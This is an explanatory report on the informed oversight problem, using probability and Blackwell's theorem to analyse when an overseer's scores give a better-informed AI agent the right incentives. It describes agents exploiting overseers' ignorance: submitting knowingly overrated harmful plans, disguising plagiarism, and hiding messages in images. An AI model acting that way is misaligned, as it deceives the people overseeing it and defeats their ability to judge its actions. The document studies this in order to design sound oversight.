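# When an overseer knows enough to judge another agent's choices

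## An overseer, an agent and the evidence each one has

Informed oversight is the problem of judging an agent's choices when the agent may know things that its overseer does not. It arises whenever an overseer scores an agent's proposed actions and the agent acts to get the highest score. AI safety researchers named the problem in 2016 because several proposals for training AI systems have this structure. A score is the overseer's estimate of how well an action would serve the overseer's aims, so it can reflect only what the overseer knows.

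*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes a research team that asks an AI system for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease. The team might approve of a plan to rent computers and search broadly through possible remedies, but disapprove of a plan to spread robotic laboratories that run fast experiments and badly damage the biosphere. If the plan states the damage, the team can grade it easily. But suppose the laboratory plan reads well, and the harm depends on a fact about the laboratories' waste that the system has investigated and the team has not. The team would give the plan a high grade in good faith, so a system that seeks high grades would submit it. What would the team have needed to know for its grade to be worth maximising?

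### Four possible worlds

*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (Liang, 2022) sets out most of the tools for answering this, which come from probability theory and the economics of information. A state is a full description of whatever matters to the question, and exactly one state is true. A prior gives each state a probability before anyone has seen any evidence. Evidence sorts the states into groups, and this sorting is called a partition. A party with that evidence learns which group contains the true state but cannot tell apart the states inside that group.

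Suppose two facts matter in the Parkinson's case: whether the laboratory site is sealed or drains into a river, and whether the waste is harmless or toxic. Together they give four possible states, or worlds. The team has visited the site and the system has analysed the waste, so each knows one fact. The payoff f(a) is how good action a really is, in arbitrary units on the overseer's own scale.

| World | Prior | Site (overseer's evidence, O) | Waste (agent's evidence, A) | f(laboratories) | f(computers) |
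|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | sealed | harmless | 10 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | sealed | toxic | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 1/4 | open | harmless | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | open | toxic | −2 | 3 |

The overseer's partition is {1, 2}, {3, 4} and the agent's is {1, 3}, {2, 4}. Both start from the same prior, which economists call a common prior, and both know how the table is laid out.

A conditional expectation is the average payoff over the worlds consistent with a party's evidence, weighted by their probabilities. The overseer's score for an action is its conditional expectation of the payoff, S(a) = E[f(a) | O]. At a sealed site the laboratories score (10 + 6)/2 = 8, and at an open site they score (10 − 2)/2 = 4. The computers score 3 at both. The laboratory plan therefore scores higher at both sites, so an agent that wants a high score submits it in all four worlds. In world 4, the overseer's payoff is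 5 points lower than it would have been with the computers.

Now bring in an observer who can read both columns. This observer's evidence refines the overseer's, which means that the observer sees everything the overseer sees and perhaps more. At an open site the observer's estimate for the laboratories is either 10 or −2. The overseer does not know which, but gives each an even chance, and the average is 4, the overseer's own score. The general rule goes by the name of iterated expectations. If evidence R refines evidence O, then

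E[ E[f(a) | R] | O ] = E[f(a) | O].

Averaging the better-informed estimate gives the less-informed one. The same is true one level down, where a party with no evidence estimates the laboratories at 6, the average of 8 and 4. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson credits a version of the rule for parties in conversation to Robin Hanson and proves it in a couple of lines. The rule holds because both sides of the equation average the same payoff over the same set of worlds, and dividing the set differently doesn't change the average.

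The rule needs the refinement. The agent in the table has seen something the overseer has not, but it has not seen the site. Its estimate for the laboratories is 10 when the waste is harmless and 2 when it is toxic. An overseer at an open site therefore expects the agent's estimate to average 6, while the overseer's own score is 4. The two differ because the agent's estimate still allows for the site being sealed, which the overseer has ruled out.

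The better-informed party needs the other's estimate but not the evidence behind it. Aaronson concludes that someone who shares an estimate should expect the listener's new estimate to match it on average, though few people's conversations work this way. Suppose Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5%, and Alice puts it at 90%. Once Alice tells Bob her figure, he has her estimate on top of everything he already knew, so by the rule she should expect his new figure to average 90%, rather than a polite compromise of 10% or 15%. He might settle on 85% or 95%, and she cannot say in advance whether he will end up above or below her own figure.

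An estimate can also reveal nothing about the evidence behind it. In an example from Liang, which uses the same two partitions as the table, an event holds only in worlds 1 and 4. Each party gives it probability 1/2 whatever they have seen, so neither learns anything when the other announces "one half". If they pooled what they had seen, they would know for certain whether the event holds. The agent's evidence can therefore settle the question for an overseer who combines it with their own, even when it is useless to the agent alone.

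### Paying the agent with the overseer's estimate

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, posed the oversight question in two posts from February and March 2016, *Adequate oversight* and *The informed oversight problem*. An agent receives an input x and produces an output y. The overseer looks at y and estimates how good it is, and the agent receives that estimate as its reward. Training pushes the agent towards outputs that earn high rewards. In the notation above, y is the action a and the reward is S(a).

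The overseer wants the agent's best attempt at a high reward to also be its best attempt at a high payoff. According to *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), the two coincide if the reward is an "efficient" estimate of the payoff relative to the agent, which roughly means that the agent can't predict whether the estimate is too high or too low. The overseer's estimate in the table is unbiased given what the overseer knows, but it fails this test. An agent that has found toxic waste knows that the laboratories' score is too high, by 2 points if the site is sealed and by 6 if it is open.

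The question of whether a better-informed overseer would be enough arose from Christiano's work on approval-directed agents, which take whatever action their overseer would rate most highly. Such an agent behaves only as well as its overseer judges, so the scheme needs a very capable overseer. Christiano proposed to get one by bootstrapping. A person working with today's agent as an assistant is more capable than the person alone. The pair can oversee the training of a somewhat better agent, which becomes the assistant in the next round, and so on. At every step the overseer is supposed to be more capable than the agent it is training. If greater capability were enough for an overseer to grade well, trust in each agent could justify trust in the next.

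*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight in chains of this kind as a game between players with chess-style ratings. Each trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes trusted. When the overseer was 400 rating points weaker in general ability, the calculated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games. Christiano, however, worried that oversight might fail even when the overseer has the advantage.

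Taylor and colleagues explain the worry with a system that writes novels and is, by most measures, less intelligent than its human reader. The system can still copy an existing book and disguise the copying with a simple rewriting scheme, so that a text search finds nothing. Anyone who compared the two books would notice, but the reader has only the system's version. Some bad actions are easier to carry out than to detect, even for a more intelligent overseer. The reader may know far more than the system about other things and still not know which book it copied, which is the one fact that bears on the grade. The overseer therefore needs to know enough that nothing the agent knows would change the overseer's estimates, and being more knowledgeable or intelligent in general does not guarantee this.

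An overseer that marks down whatever it cannot vouch for can miss good outcomes as well as bad ones. At the open site, an overseer that refuses the laboratories gets 3 for certain. One that accepts them gets 10 if the waste is harmless and −2 if it is not, for an average of 4. An overseer that knew the result of the waste test would take the laboratories when the waste was harmless and the computers when it was not, for an average of 6.5. The policy of marking down the unknown is also hard to define outside a toy example, since any real action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that it does not.

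### Where an agent's advantage can come from

The agent in the table has an advantage over the overseer because it made a private observation when it analysed the waste. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, studies a similar case in which each side has private information. Only the human knows her reward function, and only the AI knows the quality of the action it proposes, as a robot might after inspecting a place that its supervisor cannot assess. The two are on the same team. Tong compares the team's best policy with a more natural, short-sighted rule for the human, and finds a region of avoidable harm between them. In that region the AI knows that its proposed action is harmful and that a shutdown would help, but the human trusts her prior and declines to oversee. World 4 has the same structure. No one in Tong's game needs to want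 the bad outcome for it to happen, and in principle giving the overseer the AI's observation would prevent it.

Disagreements that come from different starting beliefs are harder to resolve. Suppose both parties have seen the open site and neither has tested the waste. The overseer thinks toxic and harmless waste are equally likely and scores the laboratories at 4. The agent initially thinks toxic waste is three times as likely as harmless waste, so its estimate is 10 × 1/4 − 2 × 3/4 = 1. They have the same evidence but rank the two plans in opposite orders, and neither has a test result to share. Whether the agent "knows more" depends on whose starting beliefs fit the world better, and they can't determine that from the evidence they share.

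People have long disputed how seriously to take such differences. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two Bayesian reasoners with a common prior cannot hold different estimates of the same thing once those estimates are common knowledge (each knows them, each knows that the other knows them, and so on). Critics of the theorem have often objected to its assumption of a common prior. Aaronson defends the assumption by asking what made two people's priors differ. If it was a teacher, they had the same prior before they met that teacher, and the apparent difference in priors is a difference in later experience. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson follow this reasoning back to conception and wonder whether DNA could encode a prior. Many apparent differences in starting beliefs may therefore come from private observations made long ago. This is somewhat reassuring in theory but of little practical use,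 because the overseer still lacks the experience that shaped the agent's expectations, and the agent may be unable to say what that experience was.

An agent can also be ahead of the overseer because it has done a computation that the overseer has not. This cannot happen in the table, where each party immediately knows everything that follows from its evidence. Real reasoners do not have this ability. Aaronson points out that if a state takes n bits to describe, a perfect Bayesian needs a probability for each of 2ⁿ states, which is infeasible even at n = 10,000. In an example from jessicat, an agent solves a Sudoku puzzle and hands in part of its solution. The overseer has the same grid and can find solutions of its own, but most of them do not match the agent's fragment, so it cannot tell whether the fragment belongs to any full solution. In the plagiarised novel example, the system's advantage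 could come from either observation or computation. If the reader has no access to the original, the system is ahead because it has seen something the reader has not. If the original is somewhere in a library that both can use, the system is ahead because it knows where to look.

Computation also makes "better informed" harder to define. Christiano's later post *Towards formalizing universality* takes up this problem, focusing on parties that draw different inferences from the same data. No party can be more accurate than another about every quantity, so Christiano defines the better-informed party as the one a third observer would trust. In the table, for example, suppose world 2 is the true one, where the laboratories' payoff is 6. Before visiting the site, the overseer estimates 6, which happens to be exactly right. It then correctly learns that the site is sealed, and its estimate moves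 to 8. Since learning a true fact can make a particular estimate worse, no amount of extra reasoning will make every estimate better.

When an agent's advantage over the overseer is more computation, jessicat considers letting the overseer watch the agent's thinking as well as its output, so that the overseer can use all the information the agent has. The overseer would then have to understand something about how the agent's mind is built, and the hope in 2016 was for a method that assumed much less.

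## The condition that the agent's evidence would not change the overseer's estimate

An overseer who watched the agent think would be looking for anything that ought to change the score. If there is nothing like that to find, the overseer can skip the watching. In symbols, the requirement is

E[f(a) | O, A] = E[f(a) | O] for every action a.

The right-hand side is the score, S(a). The left-hand side is the pooled estimate, the score the overseer would give after also seeing the agent's evidence. If the two are equal for every action and whatever the parties have seen, the agent's evidence is redundant for the payoff. The Parkinson's example doesn't meet this condition, because the result of the waste test would change the laboratories' score at either site.

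### Why the condition is enough

Suppose the parties share a common prior and the agent wants the highest score it can get. It has not seen O, so it has to work out what score to expect for each action:

E[S(a) | A] = E[ E[f(a) | O, A] | A ]

= E[f(a) | A].

The first line replaces the score with the pooled estimate, which the condition allows. The second line applies the rule of iterated expectations, which holds because the pooled evidence includes the agent's own. Each action's expected score therefore equals its expected payoff, so the action with the highest expected score also has the highest expected payoff. The agent doesn't have to share the overseer's aims for this to work, as long as it predicts scores well.

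These equations are about a fixed action, though, and a real agent looks at its evidence first and then picks. Picking can spoil an estimate that was fine beforehand. Bidders at an auction may guess an item's value correctly on average, and the winner will still tend to have guessed too high, because the highest guess wins. The central condition rules this out. Suppose the agent follows some rule α that turns its evidence into an action α(A). For any particular evidence, α(A) is one particular action, and the condition covers every action, so

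E[f(α(A)) | O, A] = S(α(A)).

When this condition holds, the overseer doesn't need to consider why the agent submitted this plan rather than another, because the choice can reveal at most what the agent saw, and that wouldn't change the estimate. In the Parkinson's example, however, the choice can reveal a lot. If the agent submitted the laboratories only when the waste was harmless, the submitted plan would be worth 10, but an overseer at the open site who ignored the agent's reasons for choosing it would score it at 4.

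The condition ensures that the agent's best attempt at a high score is also its best attempt at a high payoff, but that attempt may still be poor. For example, an overseer who knows nothing satisfies the condition if the agent also knows nothing, and the agent then submits whatever looks best under the prior.

### Five conditions, from strongest to weakest

Redundancy for the payoff is one of several related conditions, some stronger and some weaker. Comparing them requires a model that includes facts that affect what people observe but not the payoff. *Information Hierarchies* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2022) includes such facts by pairing each payoff-relevant state with a random number between 0 and 1, which stands for everything else that could influence the evidence. It represents an information source as a partition of these pairs, called a signal. A set of signals determines how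 accurate each source is about the state and how the sources correlate with one another. Below, "state" means only the payoff-relevant part.

| Condition | What it requires | A case that meets it but not the condition above |
|---|---|---|
| Refinement | O includes everything in A | |
| Redundant | P(state \| O, A) = P(state \| O) | A coin toss that only the agent saw |
| Redundant for the payoff | E[f(a) \| O, A] = S(a) for every a | The agent knows the payoff's spread but not its mean |
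| Error unpredictable after scoring | E[f(a) − S(a) \| A, all scores] = 0 for every a | Overseer holds bit x, agent holds bit y, payoff is 1 if they differ |
| Error unpredictable before scoring | E[f(a) − S(a) \| A] = 0 for every a | f = x + 0.25(−1)^(x+y) |

Each condition implies the one below it. An overseer who has already observed everything in A learns nothing from seeing it again, so refinement makes A redundant. If A doesn't change the overseer's probabilities for the state, it doesn't change any average computed from them, so A is redundant for the payoff. The remaining two steps use iterated expectations. An agent that sees its own evidence and the scores knows less than someone with all of O and A. If the error averages zero for that better-informed person in every case, it also averages zero for the agent. Removing the scores coarsens the agent's evidence further, and the average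 is still zero.

None of the converse implications holds. In the coin example, the agent tossed a coin that the overseer didn't see land, and the coin has nothing to do with the payoff or with anything the overseer observed. The overseer's evidence doesn't refine the agent's, but learning how the coin landed wouldn't change any of the probabilities the overseer assigns to the state. Brooks and colleagues call such a source "statistically redundant" and note that this relation is more fragile than refinement, because a further source can break it. Suppose someone gives the overseer a note about the waste, whose writer told the truth if the coin landed heads and wrote the opposite if it landed tails. The note alone is useless, since it is as likely to be false as true. Once the overseer also learns how the coin landed, it knows whether the waste is toxic. An overseer who had seen the coin from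 the start would have known this as soon as the note arrived.

In a later paper, *Comparisons of Signals*, Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica (2024) work out when one source stays better than another whatever other sources are available. The better source has to "reveal or refine": each thing it might show must either settle the state or include what the other source showed. An overseer who will keep receiving reports from elsewhere needs this condition, which is much more demanding than the agent's evidence being redundant today.

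Suppose a plan pays either 3 ± 1 or 3 ± 10, with even odds of landing above or below 3, and only the agent knows which spread applies. The overseer gives each spread an even chance and scores the plan at its mean payoff, 3. Learning the spread would change the probabilities (the chance of a payoff of 13 would go from 1/4 to either 0 or 1/2), so the agent's evidence is not redundant. But the score would stay at 3, so the evidence is redundant for the payoff. A cautious overseer might want to know the spread because the result scored at −7 would be a disaster. In that case f should give that result a lower number, since the payoff is supposed to measure how good the outcome is by the overseer's own aims. The mean then depends on the spread, and the condition fails, as it should.

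In the exclusive-or case, the overseer holds a random bit x, the agent holds an independent random bit y, and the plan is worth 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Neither can work out the plan's value without the other's evidence, as in Liang's example of two parties who both announce "one half". The overseer always scores the plan at 1/2, so an agent that sees the score cannot tell whether it is too high or too low. Learning y would change the overseer's estimate to 0 or 1, but the agent cannot exploit this.

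This holds only if no other score reveals x. If the agent could also submit an action whose payoff was x, the overseer would score that action at x, and an agent that saw both scores could work out the error in the first one. The condition in the table therefore covers all the scores, not only the score of the action in question.

The final case keeps the two random bits and sets f = x + 0.25(−1)^(x+y). The payoff is x + 0.25 if the bits match and x − 0.25 if they differ. The overseer can't tell whether they match, so it scores the plan at x. Before scoring, the agent knows y but thinks a match and a mismatch are equally likely, so it expects the overseer's error to average zero. After scoring, the agent also knows x, so it can calculate the error exactly.

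On this view, the bottom three conditions all concern whether the agent can predict the score's error. They differ in whether the agent has all of the overseer's evidence, only the scores, or neither.

### What the incentive argument needs

The two-line proof ended with E[S(a) | A] = E[f(a) | A] for every action. This is equivalent to E[f(a) − S(a) | A] = 0, the weakest condition in the table. So unpredictability before scoring is enough for an agent that chooses before it sees any scores, and the stronger conditions are useful mainly because they guarantee it.

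Whether an agent chooses before it sees any scores depends on the procedure. Suppose that in the last case the agent can also submit a safe action that everyone knows pays 0.1, and suppose both bits are 0, so the risky plan pays 0.25. If the agent must choose before seeing any scores, it expects 0.5 from the risky plan and submits it, which is the right choice given what it knows. If it can submit drafts and see their scores first, it sees 0 for the risky plan and 0.1 for the safe action. It can infer that x = 0 and that the risky plan is worth 0.25, but it submits the safe action anyway because that scores higher. An overseer who lets the agent try several versions and keep the best-scoring one therefore needs the stronger condition, unpredictability after scoring. Redundancy for the payoff is safer still, because it holds whatever part of the overseer's evidence the agent learns, and however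 the agent learns it.

Some predictable errors do no harm. If the agent knows that every score is 2 points too high, the ranking of actions is the same as before. What counts is how much more the overseer overrates one action than another. Compare the action the agent submits with a better one that it passes over. The expected payoff lost is

(overrating of the submitted action − overrating of the better one) − (expected score lead of the submitted action).

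In the Parkinson's example, an agent that has found toxic waste but hasn't seen the scores expects the laboratories to score 6 and be worth 2, and the computers to score 3 and be worth 3. It therefore expects the laboratories to be overrated by 4 and to lead by 3 in score, so the expected loss is 1 point. If the agent also sees the laboratories score 4, it knows that the site is open. It then knows that the laboratories are overrated by 6 and lead by only 1, so the loss is 5 points.

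The lead can also be zero. jessicat imagines an overseer who values pictures of cats only if they contain no hidden message, but who cannot tell whether a picture contains one. The overseer must therefore give both kinds of picture the same score. The agent knows which kind it has made, but the score gives it no reason to make the kind without a message.

### Relative efficiency

The word "efficient", which jessicat applied to an overseer's estimates, has a more general use in writing on AI alignment. *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, sets out Eliezer Yudkowsky's concept of epistemic efficiency. An agent is epistemically efficient relative to you, within some domain, if you cannot predict any directional bias in its estimates. A superintelligence may not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms a star contains, but you shouldn't expect to know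 in advance that its guess will be 10% too high. The main analogy is with the prices of heavily traded shares, which can turn out to be badly wrong even though nobody can reliably predict that a given large company's share price will rise by 10% over the next month.

The two illustrations belong in different places in the table. In the star example, you predict the error of a figure you haven't seen, which corresponds to unpredictability before scoring. Traders can see the price, so an efficient market has to meet the stricter standard of unpredictability after scoring. Oversight also reverses the roles, because Yudkowsky's efficient party is a superintelligence and the would-be critic is a human, whereas an overseer's estimates have to be efficient relative to the agent being scored.

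Arbital defends the concept by arguing that any thought process you could use to predict the superintelligence's mistake should also be available to the superintelligence, which would then correct the mistake. This relies on something like refinement, since it assumes that the superintelligence has everything you are reasoning from. A reader commenting on the entry attempts a similar but general proof: a superintelligence won't knowingly be biased, and it is by definition better than humans at predicting its own remaining errors, so no human can predict them. But the proof requires it to be better in every case, and private evidence prevents that. The analogy with market prices has the same limitation, since it concerns traders who use public information. An employee who has read an unpublished earnings report may well know which way the price is wrong.

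Christiano objected in the comments that efficiency mattered less than Yudkowsky thought. He had seen very few arguments about superintelligence that depended on it. Being efficient relative to someone roughly means being smarter than them in every way, but the systems people usually discuss are smarter only in some ways. He also didn't see the safety problem changing in kind when a system became smarter in every way. He thought efficiency was sufficient for many interesting phenomena but necessary for almost none. Someone replying to him conceded that efficiency "is often overpowered as an assumption for the conclusion being offered", but defended the concept as a plausible result of enough cognitive power and as a short answer to people who expect a very capable AI to make a mistake they can already see.

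Oversight is a partial exception to Christiano's objection, because the incentive argument does depend on a kind of efficiency. But it requires much less than an overseer who is smarter in every way. The overseer's estimates have to be efficient only about the payoffs of the available actions, and only relative to this agent. Christiano still seems to be right about thresholds. In the formula for the lost payoff, the maximum loss from the agent's choice shrinks as the differences in overrating shrink, with no jump at the point where the overseer becomes efficient.

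### The size of a failure

Since the condition can fail by a little or a lot, it is useful to have a number for how badly it fails. Fix an action, write f for its payoff and S for its score, and let T = E[f | O, A] be the pooled estimate. The score's error splits into two parts:

f − S = (f − T) + (T − S).

The first part is what even the pooled evidence leaves unknown. The second is the correction the overseer would make on learning A. Squaring both sides and averaging gives

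E[(f − S)²] = E[(f − T)²] + E[(T − S)²].

The product of the two parts has dropped out. Anyone who knows O and A knows T − S, and for that person f − T averages zero, so the product averages zero as well. Rearranged, the equation shows that

E[(E[f | O, A] − E[f | O])²]

is the amount by which the agent's evidence would reduce the overseer's mean squared error. It is zero exactly when A is redundant for the payoff of that action.

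A test that Frankel and Kamenica (2019) propose in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty* supports the use of squared error. They call a measure of information valid if it equals the value of news in some decision problem. In this case, the overseer states a number, and the loss is the squared distance between that number and the true payoff. The best number to state is the conditional expectation, so the measure equals the expected reduction in this loss from seeing the agent's evidence.

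For the two weaker conditions, we square and average the part of the error that the agent can predict, instead of the correction T − S.

| Case | Agent has all of O | Agent sees the scores | Agent sees neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories in the Parkinson's example | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| Known spread, unknown mean | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Exclusive-or | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| f = x + 0.25(−1)^(x+y) | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 0 |

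For the laboratories, the waste test would move the score by 2 points at a sealed site and by 6 at an open one. The squares of these shifts are 4 and 36, which average 20. An agent that sees only the score also gets 20, because the two sites have different scores and the score therefore identifies the site. An agent that sees neither expects the score to be off by 4, and the square of that is 16. The values never rise from left to right, because an agent with less information cannot predict more of the error.

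These figures measure errors in estimates, and the resulting losses can be much smaller. The agent that hasn't seen the scores chooses wrongly only when the waste is toxic, and then loses 1 point on average, so its expected loss over all four worlds is half a point.

The measure can also understate a problem. A correction of 1 point in every case gives an average squared correction of 1, and so does a correction of 100 points in one case out of ten thousand. An overseer worried about a poisoned river would not regard these as equally bad. The measure also covers only one action at a time. A small value for a typical plan gives little assurance if the agent can search through thousands of plans, because the search favours any plan that the overseer badly overrates.

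### When the priors differ

The proof needed a common prior in its second line, where the agent averaged the overseer's pooled estimates and got its own estimate back. With different priors the two sets of estimates belong to different people, and the averaging no longer brings them together. Christiano gave a formula for what the agent maximises instead. Suppose the central condition holds by the overseer's own probabilities, so that learning A would not change the overseer's estimates. The agent's expected score for action a is then

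Σₒ P_agent(O = o | A) × E_overseer[f(a) | O = o, A].

The agent's beliefs determine how likely each of the overseer's possible observations is, and the overseer's beliefs determine what the action would be worth given that observation.

In the Parkinson's example, suppose the agent has observed nothing and starts out giving a probability of 3/4 to an open site and, independently, 3/4 to toxic waste. The overseer still puts both at 1/2. The agent's own estimate for the laboratories is 2.5, less than the 3 points from the computers. But it expects the overseer to arrive at a score of 8 with probability 1/4 and 4 with probability 3/4, an average of 5. So it submits the laboratories, even though it considers them the worse plan.

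The mixture can even lead the agent to submit a plan that both parties think is bad. Suppose a plan is worth 1 if the site is sealed and the waste harmless, and 0 otherwise, while a safe alternative is worth 0.5. The overseer gives a sealed site a probability of 0.2 and harmless waste 0.9, while the agent gives them 0.9 and 0.2. Before any visit to the site, each therefore gives the plan an 18% chance of success and would prefer the alternative. But the agent thinks there is a 90% chance that the overseer will visit the site, find it sealed and score the plan at 0.9. The plan's expected score is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the agent submits it. If the site does turn out to be sealed, the overseer will be happy with the choice.

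Disagreement has a milder effect when the parties differ only about how likely each payoff is, and agree about how the evidence depends on the payoff. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2020), in *Information Validates the Prior*, study what one person should expect another's estimate to become after a single round of evidence. In the simplest case the overseer's new estimate is a weighted average of their old estimate and a noisy reading, with weight α on the reading. The agent expects the reading to match its own estimate on average, so it expects a score of

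(1 − α) × (overseer's prior estimate) + α × (agent's prior estimate).

If the overseer's initial estimate is 6 and the agent's is 2, the agent expects a score of 4 when α is 1/2 and 2.4 when α is 0.9. More informative evidence means a larger α, so the agent expects a well-informed overseer's score to be close to the agent's own estimate of the payoff. This weakens the agent's incentive to submit plans it thinks are worse. Kartik and colleagues prove a more general version that doesn't need the weighted average. It requires that higher readings always favour higher payoffs and that one party's prior consistently leans towards higher payoffs than the other's. Both requirements hold automatically when there are only two possible payoffs.

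The plan with the 81% expected score also has only two possible payoffs, yet the agent's expectation is far above both prior estimates of 18%. This is because the parties disagree about what the site visit would show. The agent thinks that if the plan is going to fail, there is about an 88% chance that the overseer will find a sealed site anyway. The overseer puts that chance at about 2%, and so treats a sealed site as strong evidence for a plan that the agent still expects to fail.

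## Blackwell's ordering and why greater accuracy is not enough

Checking the central condition directly requires working out how the agent's evidence would change the overseer's estimates, which is hard when only the agent knows what that evidence is. It is easier to measure how accurate each party is by testing them separately on cases where the answer is known. But even if the overseer turns out to be more accurate than the agent, the agent's evidence may still add something to what the overseer knows.

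Suppose a plan is equally likely to be good or bad. The overseer has a source that reads "good" or "bad" and is right 90% of the time for either kind of plan. The agent has a source of the same type that is right 70% of the time. An overseer who sees "good" puts the probability that the plan is good at 0.9, and an agent who sees "good" puts it at 0.7. The overseer has the better source, but these percentages alone don't determine whether the agent's reading is redundant.

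### Blackwell's theorem

The percentage of right answers isn't enough to rank two sources. Suppose half of all plans are good, and a one-sided source reads "bad" for every bad plan but also for 40% of the good ones. It is right 80% of the time. A risky action is worth 3 if the plan is good and −17 if it is bad, while refusing is worth 0, so the action is worth taking only if the probability of a good plan is at least 0.85. An overseer with the 90% source takes the action half the time and gains an average of 3 × 0.9 − 17 × 0.1 = 1.00 when they do, or 0.50 over all cases. An overseer with the one-sided source takes it only 30% of the time but is never wrong when they do, and gains an average of 0.90 over all cases. On an even bet, worth 1 if the plan is good and −1 if it is bad, the 90% source does better, by 0.40 to 0.30.

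The statistician David Blackwell studied pairs of sources for which no such reversal can happen. The theory describes each source as an experiment, a table of how likely each reading is in each state. Blackwell's theorem holds that for two experiments P and Q, the following are equivalent:

1. In every decision problem, whatever the actions and payoffs, someone with P can do at least as well on average as someone with Q.
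2. Q is a garbling of P, meaning that someone with P could produce readings exactly as accurate as Q's by adding noise that does not depend on the state.
3. P's posteriors (the probabilities people hold after a reading) are more spread out than Q's around the same mean.

Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, took the idea of comparing experiments by decision problems from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. He proved one direction of the theorem, that a garbling is never worth more than the original. He also proved the converse for two states but left it open for three or more. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credits Sherman and Stein with proving the converse for experiments with finitely many outcomes, and gives a new proof without that restriction.

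The overseer's 90% source and the agent's 70% source meet all three conditions. If the overseer flipped a random 25% of their readings, the result would be right 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of the time. The reverse is impossible, because turning 70% into 90% would require flipping −50% of the readings. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes code for this kind of check. The code searches for the noise that best turns one experiment into another, and for the lecture's pair of experiments it finds an exact match in one direction and none in the other.

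A garbling Q can't be worth more than P, because anyone with P can add the noise themselves and then act as they would have with Q. The spread of the posteriors follows from iterated expectations. If the agent's reading is a sometimes flipped copy of the overseer's and comes out "good", the overseer's own reading was "good" with probability 0.75 and "bad" with probability 0.25. The agent's belief of 0.7 is the weighted average of the overseer's possible beliefs, 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1.

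More spread-out posteriors are worth at least as much as less spread-out ones. An action's expected payoff, plotted against the probability of a good plan, is a straight line. A person who always picks the best action gets the payoff on the highest line at each probability, so their payoff follows a curve that never bends downwards. The average height of such a curve at 0.1 and 0.9 is at least its average height at 0.3 and 0.7.

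The step from value back to garbling is the difficult one to prove, because the proof must construct the noise using only the fact that P does at least as well as Q in a long list of decision problems. In *Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (2023), the economist Tilman Börgers presents this step as a game. The first player picks a rule for acting on Q's readings, together with the losses that the rule leads to in each state. The second player picks noise to add to P, and wins if the noisy version of P leads to losses no greater than Q's.

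If P is at least as good as Q in every decision problem, the second player has a winning reply to any given rule. But the theorem needs a single choice of noise that works against every rule. The game has an equilibrium, and the noise that the second player chooses there works against them all. If P with this noise gave some reading more often than Q does in some state, the first player could win by picking a rule that loses only after that reading in that state. So the noisy P never gives any reading more often than Q does, in any state. Since the probabilities in each state add up to 1, the two must match exactly.

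The ordering doesn't depend on the prior. According to the QuantEcon lecture, if P's posteriors are more spread out than Q's under one prior that gives every state some chance, they are more spread out under every prior. So an overseer and an agent who start from different beliefs will agree about which source is better.

But with three or more states, the ordering leaves many pairs of tests unranked, including some that look easy to rank. In an example from Blackwell, a test comes back positive with probability 0 in the first state, 1/2 in the second and 1 in the third. Adding noise to this test always leaves the middle probability halfway between the outer two. A much weaker test with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 fits this pattern, so it is a garbling of the first test and ranks below it. If the weaker test's middle probability is 0.51 instead, it is no longer a garbling, and it does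 better than the first test in some decision problem.

### The same accuracies with different errors

The agent's source is a garbling of the overseer's in Blackwell's sense, because noise could turn a 90% source into a 70% one. But the agent's source may not actually have been produced by adding noise to the overseer's. Here are two ways the agent could have come to have a 70% source.

In the first case, the agent has a copy of the overseer's reading that is flipped at random 25% of the time. Suppose the overseer has read "good" and then finds out that the agent's copy reads "bad". The overseer learns only that a flip occurred. Flips don't depend on whether the plan is good, so the agent's reading is redundant and the probability that the plan is good stays at 0.9.

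In the second case, the agent has a separate instrument whose errors are independent of the overseer's. Both instruments read "good" with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 if the plan is good and 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 if it is bad. When both read "good", the overseer's probability that the plan is good therefore rises from 0.9 to 0.63/0.66 = 0.955. If the agent's instrument reads "bad" instead, it falls to 0.27/0.34 = 0.794. The agent's reading now gives the overseer new information, even though both sources are as accurate as before.

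Other possibilities lie between and beyond these two. The table lists four, assuming that the two sources' errors coincide equally often for good plans and bad ones. The last column gives the average payoff per case to an overseer whose own reading is "good", who is considering the risky action and who can also see the agent's reading.

| How often both sources are wrong | Chance the overseer's reading is right if the two agree | The same chance if they disagree | Expected squared error | Worth of the risky action |
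|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1 | 0.75 | 0.075 | 1.80 |
| 3% (independent errors) | 0.955 | 0.794 | 0.084 | 1.38 |
| 7.5% (flipped copy) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 1.00 |
| 10% (agent's source is wrong whenever the overseer's is) | 0.875 | 1 | 0.088 | 1.00 |

Testing each source separately would give accuracies of 90% and 70% in every row. The agent's reading is redundant only in the third row, and any other rate of shared error would make it informative. In the last row, whenever the overseer's source is wrong, the agent's is wrong too and the two agree. A disagreement therefore proves that the overseer's source is right, and agreement slightly lowers the probability that it is.

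Under independent errors, the agent's reading lowers the expected squared error, the report's measure of failure, from 0.090 to 0.084. This makes no difference for an even bet, which the overseer takes whether the sources agree (a probability of 0.955) or disagree (0.794). But the risky action needs a probability of 0.85, so an overseer who can see the agent's reading takes that action only when the sources agree. They agree in 66% of these cases, and the action then yields 2.09 on average, so the option of taking it is worth 1.38, compared with 1.00 without the agent's reading.

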